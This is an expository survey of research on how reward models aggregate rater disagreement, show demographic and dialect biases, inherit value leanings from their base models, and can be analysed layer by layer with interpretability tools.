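In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, customers could judge a shop differently before and after learning how their purchase had turned out. Labels also vary with the person who gives them. A reward model trained on many people's labels might reflect those people in three ways, which require different evidence:

- The score averages over the raters, so it may match no individual's judgement.
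- The score matches the views of some groups more closely than those of others.
- The model can tell who the rater probably was, and scores responses as that person would.

A reward model can average raters' preferences without any information about individual raters. If 70 per cent of raters like short answers, training on the pooled labels will favour short answers, so the score will be closer to the majority's taste than to the minority's. Recognizing individual raters is harder, because a standard reward model receives only a prompt and a response and can use a rater's identity only where the text reveals it. If a developer supplies the prompts and assigns raters at random, the text contains no clue. In Anthropic's 2022 study, however, crowdworkers wrote their own side of each conversation and then chose between the responses, so their spelling or favourite topics could identify them.

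### What training does with disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, random lapses of judgement and, if a developer merges data collected under different instructions, the instructions the rater was given.

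With hidden context, Bradley-Terry training provably ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another response, averaged over the other responses. This holds when the set of responses is finite, data is unlimited, comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, and training can give each response any score independently of the others.

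The proof is short. When the loss is at its minimum, no small change to any score can reduce it. For every response a, this requires

sum over c of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(c))) = sum over c of P(a preferred to c)

where c runs over all the responses and a counts as beating itself half the time. The left side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response. A response with a larger right side, and so a higher Borda count, must therefore have a higher score. (The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores to guarantee that a minimum exists, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

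The result can conflict with a majority vote. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The last column gives the scores that minimize the loss, with C's score set to zero.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.24 |
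| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 | 0.00 |

B gets the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. The fitted scores imply that raters choose B over A 58 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent. B scores highest because everyone prefers it to C, while 40 per cent of raters put A last. Without C, A scores higher than B. The order of two responses can therefore depend on whether the data include a third response that nobody ranks first.

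Siththaranjan and colleagues note that raters may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 per cent falsely report that they prefer C to B, the Borda counts become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A wins.

The Borda count also doesn't measure how strongly each person prefers one response to another. In one of their examples, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to 20 per cent of users and −0.5 points to the rest, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6, but 80 per cent of the labels will favour leaving it out. The rankings by Borda count and by average value do agree when the differences between raters are independent noise with the same distribution for every response. But no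 method that learns only from comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

#### How far the theorem applies

Real datasets rarely compare all pairs equally often. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, drop that condition and show that the loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. When no set of scores can fit every pair, training therefore fits the common pairs best. In the example above, if the raters' opinions stay the same but eight in ten comparisons are between A and B and each of the other two pairs gets one in ten, A scores about 0.29 above B.

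Many preference datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt. With two responses, the Borda count agrees with the majority, so a reward model could reverse the majority's ranking only because of what it learned from other prompts. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because a network's scores for different texts aren't independent. The theorem is more useful for showing that pooled labels can produce a ranking most raters reject than for predicting how a particular reward model will rank responses.

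Researchers can test for averaging more directly by having many people label the same pairs. If 60 per cent choose one response, the logistic function of the score gap should be close to 0.6. A model that had learned one group's taste would be too confident on the pairs where the groups disagree.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context, which they call distributional preference learning. The model predicts a distribution of scores for each response in place of a single number. In the simpler of two versions, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

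P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, a wins 92 per cent of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, a wins only 64 per cent of the time. The other version, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several fixed score values.

To summarize a dataset, they divide the variance of the predicted means by the sum of that variance and the average variance within responses. The result, r², is 1 if the text explains all the variation in scores and lower if hidden context explains some of it. They tested the measure on Anthropic's data, half of which is labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The last column of the table shows how often an ordinary reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one, on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into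 giving harmful replies.

| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version | Harmful reply scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4 |
| Harmlessness labels | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1 |

In both versions, r² fell when the two kinds of label were mixed, although the model was never given each label's kind. Ranking replies by the 1st percentile of the predicted distribution penalizes those that some labels count strongly against. In the categorical version, this reduced the rate of preferring harmful replies from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2 per cent.

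The hidden context in this experiment was the labelling instruction, so the results show that the method can detect conflicting goals, which is not quite the same as detecting disagreement between people. A low r² is also ambiguous, because it could come from two groups with firm, opposite views or from a single group that often chose at random.

A separate distribution for each response also does not record which opinions belong to the same person. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, describe this as a failure to represent persistent annotator identity. Suppose that half the raters value responses A and B at 1 and C at 0, while the other half value A and B at 0 and C at 1. Every response is worth 1 to half the raters and 0 to the rest, so all three have the same distribution. But a system that gives A and then B gives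 one group a total of 2 and the other 0, while one that gives B and then C gives each group 1.

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider this harmless when a system judges the risk of a single response, but a problem when decisions follow one another. This also means that ten labels from a rater who always prefers brief answers would not help the model predict that rater's eleventh. The researchers instead learn a set of complete reward functions. The algorithm goes through the recorded preferences in random order. At each one, it keeps only the candidate functions that agree with it, or skips the preference if none do. Repeating this with new orders selects functions that fit different, internally consistent sets of preferences. These sets can correspond to different groups of raters, even if nobody recorded who belonged to which group.

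### Whose survey answers the scores resemble

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with the recorded opinions of different groups. The main test used 493 questions from US opinion surveys, with answers broken down by 60 demographic groups. Each question served as a prompt and each answer option as a response. Elle raised e to the power of each option's score and rescaled the results to sum to one, which gave a distribution over the answers. Its alignment with a group's answers is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they are as different as possible.

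The choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. On a second dataset, PRISM, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver reward model to 0.93 for OpenAssistant's Pythia 7B. But the models largely agreed on which groups they matched more closely. On the survey questions, the average rank correlation between two models' orderings of the groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 among income groups and 0.83 among political parties, but only 0.30 among ethnic groups. The best-matched people were from the American South and had less formal education.

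This is evidence that reward models match some groups' answers better than others', but the match may not reflect those groups' opinions. A model that gives every option almost the same score will produce a nearly even distribution, which is close to the answers of any group whose members disagree a lot. Calculating the alignment of a perfectly even distribution would be a useful control. Single survey options are also unlike the long responses these models normally score.

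The comparison also doesn't show whose labels the models learned from, because the survey respondents were not the raters. A resemblance to Southerners could come from the raters, the base model or chance. Some models learned partly from labels produced by language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system that combines such labels with human annotation, so its scores partly reflect the judgement of other models.

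### Responses in African American Language

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 cases from RewardBench that did not involve programming and converted the prompts and both responses using fixed rules, which changed the grammar and then respelled words to reflect pronunciation. They kept the original labels, assuming that the conversion had not changed which response was better.

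All 17 models were less accurate on the converted text, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A model scored a refusal higher than a reply that disclosed the PIN when the question was in mainstream English, but scored the refusal lower after the conversion removed the verb "is".

Every model also scored the original responses higher than their converted versions, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations of the paired differences. This remained true when the prompt was in African American Language. A policy trained on these scores would therefore learn to answer in mainstream English whichever variety the user wrote in.

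The results on human-written text were mixed. Mire and colleagues scored 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly social media posts in African American Language and human rewrites of them in mainstream English. Six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant preference. These texts had no prompts and looked little like chatbot responses, so they are a poor test of ordinary use. But the difference from the results on converted text suggests that the models may partly have been penalizing awkward conversions. In earlier work, speakers of the dialect rated the respelling method about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Testing an equal number of odd spellings that belong to no dialect would show how much of the effect is specific to African American Language.

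These results don't measure agreement with speakers of African American Language, since nobody asked them to label the responses. They may not want a chatbot to imitate their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot less desirable when it used the dialect than when it used standard English. A higher score for the mainstream reply would match those speakers' preference, but the loss of accuracy would still harm them.

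### When the text mentions someone's race or gender

A reward model may also change its score when the text mentions someone's race or gender. This is separate from how well it agrees with the people who labelled the data. If all the raters were men, for example, they might prefer more careful answers when the user is a woman. A model that learned this preference would treat women differently even if it agreed perfectly with its raters.

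#### Identity statements in the response

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added statements such as "I am a woman." to the start of responses. Their reward models read two responses together and judged which was better, while standard models score each response separately. The team trained them on Reddit posts, with votes as preference labels, and on Anthropic's data.

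One test of a Llama 2 model trained on legal advice from Reddit compared copies of each answer that differed only in an added statement. The copy with "I am a woman." scored higher than the one with no statement 98.8 per cent of the time, and higher than the one with "I am a man." about 90 per cent of the time. "I am black." scored higher than "I am white." 79 per cent of the time. These preferences could outweigh the content of the answers. The model normally agreed with the forum's votes on 79 per cent of pairs, but adding "I am a woman." to the worse answer reduced agreement by 18 percentage points.

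The results suggest that the preferences came mostly from the training data. Models trained on Anthropic's data favoured responses with no statement, and tended to favour "I am white." over "I am black." The base models favoured different statements before preference training, but those trained on Reddit data ended up with similar preferences.

The Reddit result could have arisen without voters favouring women or Black people. On a forum, a first-person statement may be typical of answers based on personal experience, which tend to attract votes. The same statement is odd and false in a chatbot's response. Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced the effect on accuracy by adding copies of the training pairs with random identity statements and unchanged labels. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed about the same.

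#### Identity in the prompt

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, changed the prompt and kept the response fixed. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as black or white, or as female or male, and kept the pairs for which the right answer should be the same. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored each response under both versions. The team excluded responses that mentioned race or gender in a way that would need to change to fit the other prompt.

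| Advantage of the white or male prompt | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Responses written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Responses written for the black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The same response scored higher under the white prompt 69 per cent of the time and under the male prompt 74 per cent of the time. The average difference of about 0.24 acts like the undetermined constant, so it has no effect on which response a policy learns to give, even though it looks like a preference for white people and men.

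The difference between the last two rows matters because, unlike the constant, it rewards a policy for answering the two prompts differently. For race, a response gained 0.331 − 0.153 = 0.178 more from the white prompt if it had been written for that prompt. For gender, the difference is 0.291. Changing the prompt from female to male therefore raises the score of a response written for a man by that amount relative to one written for a woman, which multiplies the predicted odds of preferring the man's response by about 1.34. Demir and colleagues split the difference equally between the two prompts and call each half an own-prompt bonus, about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender.

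The bonus means that the score depends on the person described in the prompt, even where that person's race or gender should make no difference. It doesn't show that the model has guessed who labelled the data. If a rater writes "I'm a nurse" and then judges the responses, the user and the rater are the same person, so we would expect the same scores whether the model relies on the user's description or on a guess about the rater. Telling these apart would require someone else to judge responses to the nurse's prompt.

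### How to test whether a model recognizes its raters

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, offer a set of tests that researchers could adapt to reward models. They studied datasets for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. A few crowdworkers had written most of the examples, so a model could learn those writers' habits. The team fine-tuned the language model BERT and asked three things:

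- **Does naming the writer help?** Adding an identifier for the writer raised accuracy from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9 to 84.5 per cent on MNLI, the sentence task.
- **Can a model identify the writer from the text?** On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, BERT identified the five most productive writers with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.76 to 0.91. On MNLI the scores were below 0.5.
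- **Does accuracy fall on new writers?** On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower when five writers appeared only in the test set than when the split was random.

To check whether the new writers had just written harder questions, Geva and colleagues moved 10 to 30 per cent of one writer's examples from the test set to the training set, while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy on that writer's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would be hard to explain if the questions were just difficult. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI.

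No published study appears to have run these tests on a standard reward model. The tests would need some changes, because raters of chatbot responses usually choose between texts that a language model wrote. A classifier that tries to identify the rater should therefore read only the prompt and the two responses, without the label. If it does no better than chance, there is little reason to think the reward model can recognize raters. If it does better, the prompt and responses contain information about the rater, but the reward model's score may not use it.

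The next step would be to train two reward models on equal numbers of pairs, one using a random split and the other using a split that excludes some raters from the training data. A larger drop in accuracy on the excluded raters' pairs would suggest that the model had learned something specific to the raters it was trained on. Topic is a possible confound when raters write their own prompts. If the training raters ask mostly about cooking and an excluded rater asks mostly about law, the drop may reflect a lack of legal questions in the training data. Adding some of the excluded rater's pairs would then help because they supply legal questions.

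A crossed design avoids this problem. Two raters with different tastes each write prompts, and both label the responses to all of them. The reward model trains only on each rater's labels for their own prompts. If it has learned to identify who wrote a prompt, its scores on new prompts should match the writer's preferences wherever the two raters disagree. If it has learned only which responses suit each topic, its scores should not favor the writer's preferences when both sets of prompts cover the same topics.

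Many datasets don't allow even the simpler tests, because they omit rater identifiers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports that MultiPref includes them but HelpSteer2 does not. For HelpSteer2, the paper uses each annotation's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater. Some positions had higher average ratings and others had larger gaps between responses, so the stand-ins carry some information. But they can't be used to split the data by rater, because one person's labels may appear in several positions.

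### Giving the model information about the rater

If the rater's identity matters, developers could add it to the input. Elle tested three ways of describing a demographic group in the prompt: a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, and a survey question with its answer. All three had small effects, and most models matched the target group better without the description. This is unsurprising, because the models' training data didn't describe the raters, so the models had no examples of how such a description should change the score.

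Training with rater information can work better, at least for simpler judgements. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) predicted how individual people rate toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, safety and doctor-patient communication. Their model received a learned representation of each rater and of the rater's demographic groups, and sent each input to a few specialized subnetworks. It did especially well on datasets where raters often disagreed and demographics helped predict their ratings. A fine-tuned Llama model that read the demographics as text had trouble with several of these datasets, but did best on safety, where demographics mattered little.

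These models rated single texts and were not reward models for chat. On four of the datasets, 85 to 92 per cent of the raters in the test data had also appeared in training, compared with 40 per cent on toxicity. Much of the benefit could therefore come from training on the same raters, and a developer who had only a new rater's demographics might see a smaller gain.

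## Testing what the reward model inherits from its base model

A reward model's scores may reflect leanings of its base model on questions the preference pairs don't cover. To test this, researchers can train reward models from different base models on the same preference pairs with the same settings, then compare their scores. Two runs from the same base model can also differ by chance, so to establish inheritance, the difference between base models should be larger than the difference between repeated runs and should match a leaning already measurable in the base models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models agreed substantially less when their base models came from pretraining runs with different random seeds. Two base models with the same training text and design can therefore pass on different preferences.

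### Scoring every one-word answer

Comparing two reward models on a few chosen responses could easily miss the places where they differ. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) instead use exhaustive token search. They give a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every token in its vocabulary as the whole response. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2's has about 256,000. Because every response is to the same prompt, the undetermined constant does not affect the ranking.

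They applied the method to ten open reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3. One developer had trained two of them, one based on Gemma and one on Llama, on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first, and its lowest-ranked answers were mostly scraps of programming code.

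To measure the influence of the base model, Christian and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of reward models ranked tokens. In a later paper they report that the base model accounted for about 27 per cent of the variance in the differences between rankings, in an analysis with no other explanatory variables. When they also included each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard, the coefficient for sharing a base model was only 0.05, compared with 0.69 for having similar positions, and the evidence for a separate effect of the base model was weak (p < 0.10).

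The results from these ten models aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th. The six Llama models have 8 billion or fewer and ranked between 10th and 20th. Base model, size and general ability therefore vary together, and the 27 per cent may include effects of all three.

The search also found a preference for common words. After allowing for how positive or negative each word is, more frequent words scored significantly higher in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Christian and colleagues suspect that the reward models inherited this preference from their base models, which learned to give common words high probabilities. But a common word may also be a better answer to a question like this, so the correlation is weaker evidence of inheritance than a difference between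 models trained on the same data.

### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, measured the contrast between "love" and "freedom" using two categories from psychology. Agency concerns a person's own goals, and communion concerns relationships with others. Psychologists have compiled a dictionary of words for each, such as "success" and "ability" for agency and "family" and "friendship" for communion. The team recorded how the ten reward models ranked these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, in varied wording.

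On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that each family scores certain words highly whatever the question.

The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the rankings followed a normal distribution, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61 per cent of the time. The Llama-based models' preference for agency is also only relative. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33, while Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

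A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed on the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so a model family that ranks "obedience" higher as the best thing in the world also ranks it higher as the worst. These three differences seem to reflect a bias toward the words themselves more than a positive rating of what they stand for.

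### The same split before preference training

If the reward models inherited this difference, the base models should already show it. Christian and colleagues tested this in the smallest Gemma 2 model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, ranking 82 of the nouns by the probability each model gave them as an answer. Agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma, and this again reversed on negative prompts. The difference appeared both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the original pretrained versions, so it must have arisen at least partly before any instruction or preference training.

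#### The difference between two models as a reward

They also compared the base models over the whole vocabulary that the two share. If π₁ is a starting policy and π₂ is the best policy for a reward r under the objective with a KL penalty, then

r = β × log(π₂ / π₁) + a constant for each prompt

This is the same score as DPO's, but the algebra holds even if π₂ wasn't trained from π₁. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, r is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, and researchers can rank every token by r as they would with a reward model.

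The plain log ratio has a practical fault, because it can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce. The team therefore multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities. An invented example shows the effect:

| Answer | Probability under Gemma | Probability under Llama | Log ratio | Weighted log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| Stray piece of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.000000001 | 6.9 | 0.0000000035 |

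The plain ratio ranks the piece of code as the larger difference between the models, although the code would practically never appear. The weighting ranks "Freedom" far higher.

To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "tradition", then looked for what had changed. The weighted ratio put all ten words in its top ten, and the plain ratio did not. Two measures did equally well when the test prompts lacked the formatting used in training. The team chose the one whose ranking reverses when the two models are swapped.

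Between the small Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a Markdown formatting mark. The team then compared every pairing of the Gemma 2 models with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons, so chance in one pretraining run is unlikely to explain the result.

The gap between the two words generally grew with model size, but that need not mean that larger models have stronger preferences. A larger model may put more of its probability on its most likely answer, which the weighting would magnify. The weighted ratio shows which answers would change most noticeably, but it is no longer the exact reward that would turn one model into the other.

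### How much preference data it takes to reduce the difference

For the final, controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from the same small Llama and Gemma models, with the Bradley-Terry loss and identical settings, and ran the token search after every 1,000 steps. The training data was either about 77,000 Skywork pairs or 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a separate collection, Unified Feedback. The table also includes the base model Qwen2.5 3B and two reward models that another team had trained.

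| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Difference in agency and communion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000, Unified Feedback | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000, Skywork | Narrows early, then stays |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000, Unified Feedback | Much reduced |
| Qwen with Llama or Gemma | Up to 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | More than 630,000, mixed sources | Large |

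In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and then narrowed. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "decision". The rankings of both kinds of word settled about a third of the way through training, with a gap still between the models.

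The team concludes that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Every run went through its data twice, so the runs with more pairs also had more training steps. In the Skywork runs, the gap stopped narrowing after about 50,000 to 64,000 pairs, and neither the remaining new pairs nor the second pass closed it. The 106,000-pair runs may have done better because they had more pairs, because of the particular pairs they used, or by chance. The random seeds were fixed, so we can't tell how much repeated runs would vary.

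No amount of data in the experiment was enough to close the gap for the Qwen-based model. It favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based model did, and on the Skywork data its gap seemed, if anything, to widen.

The training method may matter as much as the amount of data. The other team's models kept the base model's text-prediction layer, and their loss included a term to preserve their ability to generate text, which could also have preserved the base model's leanings. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might remove more of the difference with the same pairs.

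### Whether longer responses show the same thing

Reward models are trained mostly on pairs of responses that contain sentences and paragraphs, so "Freedom" is an odd response for one to score. Few of those pairs can have had any bearing on whether freedom is greater than love. One would therefore expect the base model to have the most influence on one-word answers to such questions. In an ordinary answer about tax or cooking, differences in accuracy and style could easily outweigh that influence. The 2025 study did search for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but with only one reward model, so it could not compare base models on these longer answers.

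The best evidence from full responses is in an appendix to *RewardBench 2*. Malik and colleagues had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. A high rank for Qwen's responses could mean only that Qwen writes better than the others, so the researchers compared how different reward models ranked the same responses. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than reward models built on other bases did. This held when the researchers separated the reward models by training data, although those trained on the Tulu preference data, which includes Tulu's own responses, favoured Tulu's responses more.

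This confirms that something from the base model affects the scores of ordinary responses. It provides little evidence about agency and communion, because a reward model might respond to familiar phrasing without favoring any of the values it expresses.

Reward models also inherit abilities. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on the same mixture of Skywork and Tulu pairs. The table shows their accuracy on parts of RewardBench 2.

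| Base model | Math (%) | Safety (%) | Focus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained only | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, built on that Llama model | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, pretrained only | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

The reward model built on Qwen Instruct scored about 10 points higher on mathematics and about 10 points lower on safety than the one built on Llama Instruct. The first three rows share pretraining, so the differences between them must come from later stages or from the settings, which varied because the table gives the best run for each base model. Gaps of a point or two therefore mean little, but the choice of settings probably doesn't explain a gap of 10 points.

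The preference pairs seem to matter more than the base model when they bear directly on a feature. In Fein and colleagues' tests, the Llama-based and Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, which had the same preference training, penalized hedging to a similar degree. Kumar and colleagues' models also ended up with similar preferences after training on Reddit data, although their base models had differed.

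#### Leanings that all base models share

Comparing base models can reveal only the leanings on which they differ. If they all learned a similar outlook from similar text, the reward models built on them could inherit it, and the comparison would not detect it.

Several results would fit such a shared inheritance. Elle's seven reward models largely agreed on which age groups' survey answers they matched best, with an average rank correlation of 0.8, but they hardly agreed about citizens and non-citizens (0.05). *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) reports that reward models trained from Pythia base models on datasets about truthfulness usually scored left-leaning political statements above right-leaning ones, even after the researchers removed explicitly political examples from the training data. The lean usually grew with model size. It could have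 come from the base models or from subtler patterns in the remaining examples, and the researchers did not determine which.

Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, *EVALUESTEER*, that could be used for a better test on full responses. They had GPT-4o answer real users' questions with pairs of responses that imply opposite positions on items from the World Values Survey, such as whether immigration increases crime. GPT-4o then rewrote each response in 16 styles, so value and style vary independently. They tested four general language models as judges and two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. Without information about the user, the models tended to favour secular values and long, confident answers. Scoring these pairs with reward models trained on identical data from different base models would show whether the differences in one-word answers also appear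 in full responses.

#### The policy has a base model too

A policy can also keep tendencies from its own base model, regardless of what the reward model scores highly. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama policies on two preference datasets, using either DPO or reinforcement learning. They then described situations to the policies, such as a friend asking about a cake that deserves one star, and had them choose among eight replies. From these choices, they estimated how much weight each policy gave to being informative and to being kind.

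The Qwen policies gave more weight to being informative than the Llama policies did, under both datasets and both methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and different feedback shifted the policies without making them alike. In the reinforcement learning runs, every policy trained against the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama. The reward model therefore can't explain why the Qwen and Llama policies still differed. After reinforcement learning, all four policies did give similar weight to appearing informative rather than kind, while after DPO the Qwen policies remained further towards the informative end.

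## Finding and changing what drives the score inside the model

Comparing reward models built on different base models can show that a preference carried over, but not which part of the network produces it. To find that, researchers have to trace the score back through the layers. This is easier for a reward model than for a chatbot, which outputs a probability for every token in a large vocabulary, so that a researcher must first decide which tokens to explain. A reward model outputs one number, and the last activation, h, affects it only through w, the weight vector of the reward head. Researchers can also use existing preference pairs to study what made one response score higher than the other.

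### Splitting the score by layer

The language models behind these reward models keep a running total for each token. It starts as a list of numbers, e, that stands for the token itself. Each layer then adds two outputs to it. The attention output, a, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP output, m, comes from further processing of that token's own total. After L layers, the total at the last token is

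h = e + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

The score is w · h plus a constant, so multiplying each term by w splits the score into contributions:

score = w · e + (w · a₁ + w · m₁) + … + (w · a_L + w · m_L) + constant

A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions. Subtracting one response's contributions from the other's splits the gap between their scores in the same way, and the constant cancels. The network also rescales h just before the head, so the sum is exact only if every term is rescaled by the same factor.

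Nadaf (2026) applied the method to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM with *reward-lens*, a software library for this kind of analysis, using about 695 pairs from the original RewardBench. For each pair, the library multiplies the running total after every layer by w and finds the point at which the gap reaches half its final size. In the Skywork model, this happened about 90 per cent of the way through the layers, whether the pair concerned helpfulness, safety, correctness or verbosity. In ArmoRM, the averages ranged from 64 to 78 per cent, and individual pairs varied much more. The ArmoRM results are less exact because the model combines 19 scores using weights that depend on the prompt. It therefore has no single w, and Nadaf used the average of the 19 directions instead.

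The largest contributions came from the end of the network. In both models, the last MLP was among the top ten components in at least 192 of every 200 pairs. In the Skywork model, any two kinds of pair had at least nine of their ten most often important components in common. Splitting the score by layer therefore can't separate a preference for safety from a preference for correctness in this model.

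The Skywork model may still compute which response is better before its last few layers and represent that information along directions other than w.

### Why contribution and causal effect can differ

For activation patching, Nadaf ran the model on the preferred response, replaced one component's output with its output on the rejected response, and recorded how much the score changed.

In a hypothetical case, an early MLP responds to an arithmetic slip by adding a signal orthogonal to w, and the last MLP responds to that signal by lowering the score by one point. The decomposition assigns the whole point to the last MLP and nothing to the early one, but patching either of them changes the score by a point. Conversely, an earlier component can have a large contribution but a small causal effect if a later component makes up for its loss.

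Nadaf compared the two measures across 64 components. Patching every component for one pair takes about half an hour, and the comparison used only one pair per category. The table gives the rank correlation between the sizes of a component's contribution and its patching effect.

| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.45 | −0.28 |
| Correctness | −0.26 | 0.13 |
| Safety | −0.07 | 0.08 |
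| Average | −0.26 | −0.03 |

In the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed most (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 points), but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the first and second MLPs had the largest effects (30.3 and 11.5 points).

Nadaf attributes the small effects of the late MLPs to redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for whatever the patch removes. This can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the rescaling and the head come after it. A likelier cause is that the library copies activations by position, up to the length of the shorter text. For example, the fifth token's activation in one text replaces the fifth token's in the other. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the preferred response keeps its own activation. The head uses only that token, so patching the last MLP would then have no effect.

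The same procedure could exaggerate the effect of the first layers. Patching them replaces information about individual words at nearly every position, so the later layers receive a mix of two texts. The average gap for helpfulness pairs was 6.4 points, so an effect of 30.3 looks more like a reaction to garbled input than the loss of a preference. The warning that contributions are not causes still holds, since it follows from how the network computes. But measuring how much contributions differ from causal effects would require many pairs that differ in a single word or number, so that their tokens line up.

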